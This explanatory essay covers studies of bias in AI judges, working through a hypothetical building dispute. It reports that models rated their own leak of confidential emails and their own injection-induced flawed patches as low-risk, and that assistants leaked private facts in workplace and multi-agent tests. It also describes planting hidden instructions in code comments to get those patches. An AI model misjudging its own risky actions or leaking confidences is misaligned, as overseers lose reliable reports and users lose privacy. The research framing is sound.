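In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested both predictions on questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and each then judged all six models' wrong answers in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

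The models also solved 1,503 questions again without seeing the original wrong answer. Because the same model was answering each time, a fresh look at the evidence corrected only 8% of the answers and led to the same or a compatible error in 76% of cases.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the models preferred their own answers, right or wrong. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they found that judges favoured their own wrong answers by about 18 percentage points on average and their own right answers by about 10. They take the difference as a sign that general self-preference can't explain everything. But the preference for right answers may arise without any favouritism, because a judge that has the question wrong may reject another model's correct answer for that reason. The difference between the two preferences also varied a lot between models; it was 26 points for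 Gemma 4 and slightly negative for two of the others.

The effect also appears outside images. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. Models that solved more problems were better judges overall. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other model families, but more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. In a subset of 12 models, a model accepted another's wrong solutions more often when the two models' solutions were closer in meaning.

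Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped most when it was a different job from solving. A completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve, whereas checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. In the building dispute, it is easy to check whether the dates in the site diary add up to nine weeks, but the judge has to do the same work as the helper to decide what the notice clause requires.

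### How often different models make the same mistake

A judge from another company may also share the helper's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

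Two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company, but also when both were more accurate. Company names can therefore be a poor guide to which models make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

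Models' errors can overlap more in a specialised field. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Its explanation is that one wrong option was often attractive. A legal dispute could easily contain similar traps, such as a clause that looks standard but has an unusual deadline.

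These percentages can exaggerate the danger because they leave out questions that one of the models gets right. Suppose a judge from another company also gets half of the helper's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the helper on 60% of those shared misses. The judge then repeats the helper's error on 30% of the questions the helper missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to this one, the share of matching wrong answers among all questions that at least one model gets wrong.

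Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors distort grading. They used one model's answers as the marking key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the model that supplied the key, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. The extra benefit to weaker related models arose even though the procedure took no account of who wrote an answer or how it read.

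### What yes-or-no criteria change

Pombal and colleagues found that, on simple instructions, judging with a rubric produced less self-preference than choosing between two outputs, but about as much as giving a single total score. Checking one criterion at a time was slightly worse than checking the whole list at once. The advantage of a rubric may therefore come mostly from not comparing the judge's own work directly with a rival's, rather than from narrowing what the judge has to decide.

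The bias persisted even on criteria with objectively correct answers. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed, or 38%. For programs by unrelated models, it wrongly passed about 2% of the failed tests, which gives its ratio of 20.

Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most of these groups, though in the easiest group it passed none of its own failures. When they compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12.

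Those controls match the difficulty of the test but not the type of mistake, so GPT-5 may still be catching a rival's typos and missing its own misreading of the task. Whether a program passes a test is objective, but a judge that doesn't run the program has to work out what it does, and can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

Other results from the study fit this reading. Long programs are harder to check, and self-preference on code rose with the length of the judge's own program, from a ratio of 0.90 for the shortest quarter to 5.32 for the longest. Judges from five different families also tended to pass the same failures. Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that every model's program had failed, and the judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would produce. Because the right verdict was always "fail", this extra agreement can only come from shared errors.

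More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort above the default increased its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

For criteria that call for judgement, the study used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria. HealthBench has no reference verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and the smallest Gemma model scored its own 10.9 points higher. The two Llama models were stricter with their own answers than with those of other families. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, though the estimate for communication is very uncertain. In the building dispute,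 a criterion such as "the claim explains the delay clearly" probably leaves more room for bias than one about the date of a notice.

### When the judge never learns who wrote the text

Removing the author's name reliably prevents only the bias caused by the name itself. Judges may also favour text because they recognise it as their own, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of names, because it is a correlation that shared habits could also produce. If judges do recognise their own text, removing the name won't stop them, though rewriting the text might.

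Familiar wording probably contributes, even when the model doesn't know who wrote the text. Roytburg and colleagues found that on certain tasks, including translation and following instructions, some self-preference remained after they applied their control. The cause is not yet known, but familiar wording is one possibility. If it does play a part, writing her own letter puts the homeowner at a disadvantage, even if the judge doesn't know who wrote either document.

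Shared error is the explanation with the strongest evidence, and on questions with a right answer it may account for most of what looks like self-preference. It would also do the homeowner the most harm. If the judge misreads the notice clause in the same way as the helper, it will repeat the error even when the claim is anonymous and the context is fresh, and even if the builder wrote every word himself.

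## Judging work from earlier in the same conversation

Suppose the builder asks the assistant to decide the dispute in the same chat where it drafted his claim. The assistant then has the claim in its context as something it has already said. Any extra leniency this causes is self-attribution bias. Researchers can measure it without the corrections for quality that self-preference requires, because they compare judgments of the same text at different places in the conversation.

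### Three places for the same patch

Khullar and colleagues compare three formats for having a model rate its own work, such as a patch meant to fix a fault in a program. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline format, the patch appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, so its position doesn't suggest that the model wrote it. If the patch scores 4 out of 10 for correctness in the baseline and 7 as the model's earlier message, the bias is 3 points.

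The experimenters also vary who really produced the work. In the on-policy arm, the model rates something it has just produced. In the off-policy arm, it rates another model's or a person's work, which the experimenters can insert into the conversation as though the model had said it. This works because the model's only record of the conversation is the text the application sends it.

The study covers ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of GPT-5, and two open models from OpenAI. Its methods section also lists GPT-4o, which would make eleven. The main experiments use four kinds of work.

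| Work | Who produced it | What the judge gives | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for real software faults, from a collection called SWE-bench | The judge's model or another model | Correctness, 0 to 10 | The software's own tests |
| Patches with a security flaw | The judge's model or another model | Risk, 0 to 10, and whether to approve | The study kept only flawed patches |
| 200 computer-use situations, half of them involving scam emails | The experimenters supplied them | Risk, 0 to 10 | The researchers' own risk estimates |
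| Actions by an assistant that can leak confidential company emails | The judge's model | Risk, 0 to 10 | None |

The researchers got the flawed patches by hiding instructions in code comments for the model to do something unsafe, such as using an outside component without pinning its version. This is a simple prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model reads while doing another task. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions.

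### How far the ratings move

For the software fixes, Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that scores every good patch above every bad one has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

Suppose two good patches score 7 and 9, and two bad ones score 3 and 6. The good patch scores higher in all four pairs of a good and a bad patch, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge adds a point to every score, the AUROC doesn't change. But if it adds two points only to the bad patches, they score 5 and 8. The good patch with a 7 now scores lower than the bad one with an 8, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

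When the judge rated its own model's patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was an earlier message and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. A bad patch outscored a good one in roughly 1 pair in 100 in the baseline and roughly 11 in 100 in the same-turn format. As in the example, ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point. Still, the judge becomes worse at telling good patches from bad. In the building dispute, a weak claim would gain more from its position in the conversation than a strong one.

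The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given how often judges in other studies repeated their own model's mistakes. A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong noticed that judges gave similar scores to different models' code, and asked whether the tasks were too easy or the judges too weak. On harder work, the judge might miss many errors even in a new conversation, and the position of the text might then matter less.

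The results for risk are more alarming. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch written by following a planted instruction when the patch was presented as the judge's own work. Every patch contained a flaw, so every such approval was a mistake. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself earlier in the same conversation. Such large reversals were infrequent, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Random variation would have produced both kinds about equally often.

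An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found a similar effect even when the model did not choose the action. After the experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the problem

In the off-policy arm of the software test, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. Khullar and colleagues conclude that developers who test a judge on stored examples from elsewhere will overestimate how well it judges its own work.

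However, the paper describes this comparison in two incompatible ways. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code and rated it in the on-policy arm, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it in the off-policy arm. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge in both arms. If the caption is right, the arms differ in which model judged the code as well as in whether the judge wrote it, and Claude Sonnet 4 may just be less affected by the format. This problem doesn't affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 within the on-policy arm, because that is a difference between formats.

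Better evidence comes from experiments in which many models rate one another's work. For each pair of models, Khullar and colleagues calculated how much a rating changed between the baseline and a format that attributed the work to the rater. The change was generally largest when the same model had written and rated the work. This held for software fixes, risky code and stories about ethical dilemmas. General leniency would not produce this pattern, because it would affect both formats equally and cancel out.

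The same pattern bears on a LessWrong reader's question about how much of the effect comes from the work appearing in the context twice, once when the model produces it and again when someone asks for a rating. Repetition might well raise a score, but on its own it should also raise the score of another model's inserted work.

Suppose a company tests its judge on 1,000 patches that an older model wrote, and finds that blocking every patch that scores below 7 stops 95% of the bad ones. The company then has the judge review patches that the judge itself wrote earlier in the same chat. Bad patches that would have scored 5 or 6 now score 7 or 8 and get through. The company's test did not reveal this problem because the judge had written none of the patches in it.

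The effect in off-policy tests was not always small, and it was sometimes reversed. In the computer-use situations, ratings shifted noticeably even though the judge's model had not chosen the actions. With essays the models had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. Presenting text as a model's own is therefore a poor substitute for having the model write it.

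It is unclear why real authorship matters so much when the inserted text is in the same place in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers. Alternatively, a model's own patch might fit the conversation better than an inserted one, making a favourable rating a more natural continuation. The paper's experiments don't separate these explanations.

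### Saying who wrote it

The researchers also showed the judge a flawed patch in a new conversation and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each judge's average ratings in these three cases were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch was placed in an earlier turn with no statement about who wrote it.

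This seems to conflict with *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, in which labels alone changed the scores. But the label effect on research proposals was only 0.20 points out of 10, which would fit within the half-point spread here. Labels probably have an effect, but it is small compared with the effect of position on a model's own work.

Telling a model who wrote an answer may work better at removing the bias than at creating it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer after advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time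 when it could see it and 32.5% when it could not. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, the difference disappeared. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

In a very easy test, where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was left in place, so it was not simply copying what it saw. The bias seems to matter most when the model is unsure, which is also when parties most need a judge.

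In the builder's chat, someone could try telling the assistant that another system drafted the claim. That would be false, and an approach that works for one-letter answers may not work for a long document. Judging the claim in a fresh context makes the lie unnecessary.

### When the other side objects

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. They calculated how confident it should have been after hearing the advice, using Bayes' rule. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The correct confidence is then:

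(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Under the rule, opposing advice should make Gemma less sure but not change its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the rule required and made it change its answer 85% of the time. Advice that agreed with it had roughly the correct effect.

When Gemma's first answer was visible, opposing advice changed it only 39% of the time. Gemma's final confidence was about 0.09 too high on average, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. Its bias toward its own answer partly offset its tendency to give objections too much weight.

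In the builder's case, if the homeowner replies in the chat where the assistant drafted the claim, her objection has to overcome the assistant's earlier position. A fresh judge that reads only the claim followed by her reply may give way to her too readily. But Gemma's adviser was another model with a stated accuracy, and a judge might treat a party to a dispute differently. A judge that hasn't taken a position before reading both documents also has no answer of its own to abandon.

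### Correcting the user but not itself

A related experiment tests whether a model corrects an error without being asked to check for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest example, the model points out the mistake when the user states that 1 + 1 = 3, but finishes its reply without a correction when the statement is its own.

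Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − (share correct when the error is the model's) / (share correct when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its rate of correct answers when an error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the correct answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The measured average across 14 open models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so they didn't fail for lack of knowledge.

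The errors in Tsui's test were inserted, so the test was off-policy, yet the effect was large. The difference from the software results may come from the task. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, which prompts the model to look for faults. In Tsui's test, the model only had to continue its own reply when the error was in that reply, but when the error came from the user, it had to write a new reply to a false statement. Tsui recognises that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and so makes no claim about authorship. A judge asked to check a claim probably has a smaller blind spot than the one Tsui measured.

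Tsui also tested real errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from a user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, which fits the evidence that a judge often repeats its own model's mistakes in a fresh context. If the assistant misread the notice clause when it drafted the claim, it has only a modest chance of noticing the mistake in a new conversation.

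The blind spot seems to come largely from training. Words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", are almost absent from several common sets of training conversations, which mostly contain polished answers, but are frequent in the output of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

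### Whether more reasoning helps

Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too, although such models had a small or even negative blind spot in Tsui's test. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated risky code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The two results are compatible. Tsui measures whether a model interrupts an answer to correct it, and training on worked reasoning gives the model practice in doing that. Rating a finished patch is a different task, and longer reasoning can just as well produce more arguments for the patch. In some cases the bias did weaken with longer reasoning. Khullar and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible explanation, that the interaction as a whole then becomes more off-policy.

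### Longer work and a newer model

Khullar and colleagues tested short conversations, not long tasks with many turns or conversations in which a summary has replaced the early messages. The builder's chat might contain six drafts and an argument about tone. Each draft might commit the assistant further to the builder's account, or a summary might reduce the history to a few neutral lines.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and somewhat longer work. The model produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them, either in the conversation that produced them or in a fresh one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer finds.

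| Review | Planted errors found | Reported faults that matched one | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Twice, in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Once, in a fresh conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

A review in a fresh conversation was not significantly better than a single review in the same conversation (p = 0.26). It was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, but the reviews in that comparison also differed in language. Song excluded one of three same-conversation runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh-conversation review would have been significantly better than the single review.

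This is weak evidence against self-attribution bias. Song planted the errors, so the model was looking for faults it had not made, and the software results suggest the bias is often small in that case. The fresh reviewer also lacked the original request, which the reviewer in the same conversation could see, as Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Losing the earlier conversation may have made the reviewer more critical while losing the request made it less informed, and the design can't separate these effects.

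Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found that four models showed little or no favouritism, even towards text they had actually written, when revising it to meet instructions that a program could check. It may be easier to revise a text impartially than to approve it, because the reviser can make a change without first giving the original a bad mark.

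### Writing one side of an argument

The builder's assistant wrote a document arguing that the homeowner caused the delay. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing a one-sided argument shifts a model's later opinions. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral essay about a statistical topic. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. Its ratings moved about one standard deviation in the direction of the essay, far more than in similar experiments with people.

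In a second study with 900 trials, GPT-4o was either told to write a particular essay or told it could choose freely, with a hint about which essay was needed. Compared with a neutral essay, writing a favourable one raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.95 standard deviations when it was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it was nominally free to choose. Writing a critical essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. Differences in essay quality did not account for the effect of choice. Psychologists explain a similar pattern in people by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own view, which people reduce by changing the view.

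Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that no such process is needed. They repeated the first study three times and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings shifted with the essay's slant whether it came from the model or the user, so one-sided text in the context is enough to move a model's opinion. Lehr and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Cummins et al.* that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offer new data in support.

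The objection explains the basic shift well, but the repeated study did not vary the offer of a choice. Cummins and colleagues point out that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and the offer of a choice may be one such change.

The two explanations lead to different remedies for the homeowner. Adding her own letter to the chat should make the assistant's judgment more balanced if the problem is slanted text. It will help less if the problem is the assistant's earlier role, because her letter arrives as a user's document while the claim is still in the assistant's own words. The results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that both matter, since the same patch got different ratings depending on whether it appeared in the user's turn or the assistant's.

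### How far the human comparison goes

The closest human parallel is probably escalation of commitment, in which people carry on with a failing course of action. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the psychologist Barry Staw linked this to responsibility, with people holding on more to decisions they made themselves. Models likewise tend to be more lenient towards work they actually produced than towards work that experimenters inserted into the conversation.

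But the comparison is a poor guide to causes. Dissonance theory is less secure than textbook accounts suggest. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses an unsuccessful attempt by many laboratories to replicate the essay experiment with people. Gemma's behaviour also differs from ordinary stubbornness, because it overweighted objections but gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. Tsui could reduce the blind spot by changing the training examples, which suggests that the cause is learned patterns of text rather than a need to feel consistent.

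The comparison also suggests the wrong remedies, such as waiting. A few weeks away from the case might help a person who has argued one side judge it better, but a model that returns to the same chat after that time has the same context as before, including its statement that the homeowner's window changes caused the delay.

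## Judging a party after hearing its confidences

The chat in which the assistant drafted the claim also contains the builder's remark about the empty site. If the AI system then judges the dispute in that chat, it may use the remark against the builder, who can't answer it because nobody has raised it. It may reveal the remark to the homeowner, for instance in the reasons for its decision. It may also accept the builder's version of events before it reads the homeowner's letter, and so treat the letter only as objections to that version.

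Avoiding one of these harms can make another worse. A judge that keeps the builder's secret can still use it in its decision, and then neither party can see why they won or lost. Revealing the secret breaks the builder's confidence but lets him respond.

### What a half-ignored secret still does

Suppose the dispute turns on whether the builder caused three of the nine weeks' delay, and the record leaves the judge at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a builder is four times as likely to make the remark about the crew if he caused those weeks as if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, the remark multiplies the odds by four:

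Odds = 1 × 4 = 4, so the probability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

A judge that fully disregards the remark stays at 50%. One that only manages to discount it, so that it multiplies the odds by two, gets:

Odds = 1 × 2 = 2, so the probability is 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 67%

If the homeowner wins this point whenever her account is more likely than not, the discount doesn't change the ruling, because she wins at 67% as well as at 80%. When the record is evenly balanced, any factor above 1 decides the case in her favor. A lopsided record is safer. If, based on the documents, there is only a 10% chance that the builder caused the delay, even the full factor of four raises it to 31%, and the builder still wins.

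### Sitting judges who knew too much

Judges often learn things that they must then ignore. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested how well 265 sitting American judges did this at five training conferences. Each judge ruled on several invented cases. For every case, some judges received a control version, and others received the same facts plus information they were legally required to disregard.

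In a case resembling the builder's, a consultant claimed that, over breakfast, a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges also had to decide whether a recording of the consultant with his lawyer was privileged, meaning that the court could not use it. In the recording, he admitted that he had never asked for the credit. The consultant won before 25 of the 45 judges who knew nothing of the recording, but before only 7 of the 24 who had ruled it privileged, about the same rate as among the judges who allowed it (3 of 12).

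Self-selection doesn't explain the drop. The judges who excluded the recording chose to do so and may have differed from the control judges in other ways, but the consultant won before only 28% of all 36 judges who knew about the recording. One judge added a box labeled "recuse self" to the form and ticked it.

The table gives the results for all seven kinds of information, with the two settlement demands on separate rows. Where judges had to rule on whether they could use the information, the last column covers only those who decided they could not.

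| What the judges should have ignored | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged admission | 55.6% ruled for the plaintiff | 29.2% |
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
| Facts a defendant revealed under a promise not to use them | Average sentence of 78 months | 85.9 months |
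| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a police search found | 23.9% found the search justified | 27.7% |
| A confession obtained after police refused a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

In the settlement case, the judge had tried to mediate a settlement and had heard the plaintiff's demand during the talks. A few judges made very large awards, so the averages overstate the effect. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. Both shifts in the awards were statistically significant, even though judges had a reminder on the form that settlement talks were not evidence.

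In the sentencing case, a convicted drug offender told prosecutors about his other activities after they explicitly agreed not to use the information against him. They then asked for a longer sentence because of it. Thirteen judges refused the request, but seven of them still gave more than the minimum of 78 months. All twelve control judges in the analysis gave exactly the minimum. These groups are small, and Wistrich and colleagues left out a thirteenth control judge who had gone below the minimum.

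In the last two rows, the judges seem to have managed to ignore what they knew. The samples were large enough to detect a 30-percentage-point gap about nine times in ten, but would usually have missed a 10-point gap. The judges may have used rules of thumb for police searches that limited the effect of knowing the outcome. Wistrich and colleagues also suggest that judges resist forbidden information better when a higher court is likely to review the decision, though they say this needs more data. If they are right, the builder has little protection, because nobody reviews the assistant's ruling.

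The judges may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to ignore the information. A judge who heard the consultant admit that he never asked for the credit may not have wanted to give it to him. Wistrich and colleagues think inability is the better explanation, partly because of the settlement awards. A sense of justice seems unlikely to lead a judge to award a man less for a lost arm because his lawyer opened with a low demand.

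### Instructions to disregard

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply more when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

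A more recent experiment gives an idea of how much an instruction can do. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) played 1,432 Americans, acting as jurors, a recorded summary of the evidence against an employee accused of stealing $5,200. The researchers had chosen an evenly balanced case. In one version, the jurors also learned that the employee had admitted the theft in an illegally tapped phone call.

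About 56% of jurors convicted when they hadn't heard about the call, and about 94% did when they had. Engel and colleagues then tried four ways to get jurors to ignore it. After a plain instruction, about 82% convicted, and explaining the employee's constitutional rights did no better. The rate was about 75% both when the judge acknowledged that ignoring the call was hard and asked jurors to try, and when jurors could earn 50 cents by matching the majority verdict of people who had never heard about the call.

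The call multiplied the odds of a conviction by 12.5, and the instructions cut that factor to between 2.3 and 3.7. That is a much larger discount than in the builder's example, but the conviction rate was still roughly 19 to 27 percentage points too high. The two sets of figures are only loosely comparable, because these are odds across a group of jurors rather than one juror's degree of belief.

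Not all forbidden information has this effect. Engel and colleagues expected a criminal record to count against the employee, but none of the several versions they tried raised the conviction rate significantly. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, found that jurors could ignore neutral evidence but not unusual evidence.

This makes some studies of instructions hard to interpret. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, found that telling jurors to disregard an old conviction made no significant difference to their verdicts. But the conviction itself had no significant effect in that experiment, so the instruction had little to correct. They also tried a package of four measures, which included asking jurors at the start to commit to ignoring forbidden evidence. The package did better than the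 instruction alone, but only just, and only on a test that looked for an effect in the expected direction.

The builder's remark is more like the phone call than the criminal record, because it is an admission about the question in dispute. People seem to find that kind of information the hardest to put aside.

### Telling a model to ignore something

The closest experiments on AI judges tested the influence of earlier scores rather than confidences. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also told the models that the text was a revision and gave a supposed score for an earlier attempt. They had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

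Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed its scores. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. In a closer look at a few models and tasks, whether the note included a low score mattered much more than how low the score was. The note also mentioned the revision and the number of attempts, so the score may not account for the whole drop.

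Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried warning the judge to disregard the note, on one model and one scoring task. Neither the warning nor asking the model to reason step by step reduced the effect. They also ran a classification task from industry, with correct answers supplied by people. A false earlier label changed about 10% of the model's correct judgments to match that label, but the warning improved accuracy. A warning may therefore help in some settings, and a company would need to test it on its own model and task.

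*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites similar results from other studies. It describes models that missed more faults in code after reading a false assurance that the code was safe, and instructions did not reliably fix this. It also gives a counterexample, in which judges often ignored an incorrect reference answer. This may be because a judge can check a reference answer against what it knows but cannot check an earlier score.

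None of this applies directly to a confidence. A random score is useless, so a good judge loses no accuracy by ignoring it. The builder's remark is good evidence about the delay, so ignoring it means deliberately giving a less accurate answer, which may be harder for a model trained to be accurate. But "do not use what the builder told you in private" is a clear rule with an obvious reason, and Steblay and colleagues' results suggest that giving a reason helps, at least with people.

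The builder's remark could also influence how the judge reads everything else. Suppose the site diary for one of the empty weeks says only "prep work". A judge that knows about the other job may find this entry suspicious and sincerely write that the diary fails to account for the week. Because it doesn't mention the remark, the judge may seem to have followed the instruction, but it might have accepted the entry if it hadn't heard the remark.

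### Keeping the secret

A judge normally explains its decision to both sides, so it has to write for one reader who knows the secret and another who doesn't. This is harder for models than keeping a secret from one person. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues built 562 artificial workplace chats for *MuPPET* (2026), in which an assistant acts for one employee. The assistant's notes about that employee mix private facts, such as a health condition, with useful ones, such as a preference for lighter shifts. A colleague then asks a question that the assistant can answer without revealing the private facts.

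The assistant received the same material in group and one-to-one conversations, along with instructions about who should not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked private facts in 14.2% of one-to-one conversations and 26.7% of group conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9.9% and 23.5%. Four of the five smaller open models also leaked more in groups, and all five leaked in more than half of the group conversations.

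Ruzzetti and colleagues used a model to detect the leaks, and counted an answer as a leak if it stated or strongly implied a private fact. This wider definition suits the reasons given for a legal decision. If the assistant deducts exactly three weeks from the builder's claim, and nothing in the record supports that number, the homeowner may well guess that the builder admitted something.

The chats concern schedules and travel, not disputes, so the rates are not estimates for an AI judge. A judge's task could be easier because there are only two parties and one clear boundary between them. It could also be harder because the private fact bears directly on the result of the building dispute, whereas a good answer in the workplace chats rarely required it.

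Secrets can still leak when the work is split between several agents. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. A single agent leaked private data in its final output 43.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% for a group of agents working together. But the grouped agents also passed private data to one another through messages and shared memory, and when those routes were counted, 68.9% of the multi-agent runs leaked some private data. If the platform assigns one agent to help the builder and another to make the decision, the second agent may have received a secret even if its final ruling doesn't mention it.

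### Taking in one side's story

The builder's assistant can become biased in his favour even if he tells it no secrets. By the time the homeowner replies, it may have spent an hour working from his account of the job, the documents he chose and his complaints about her. Models are prone to sycophancy, putting agreement with the user or flattery over accuracy or independent judgement.

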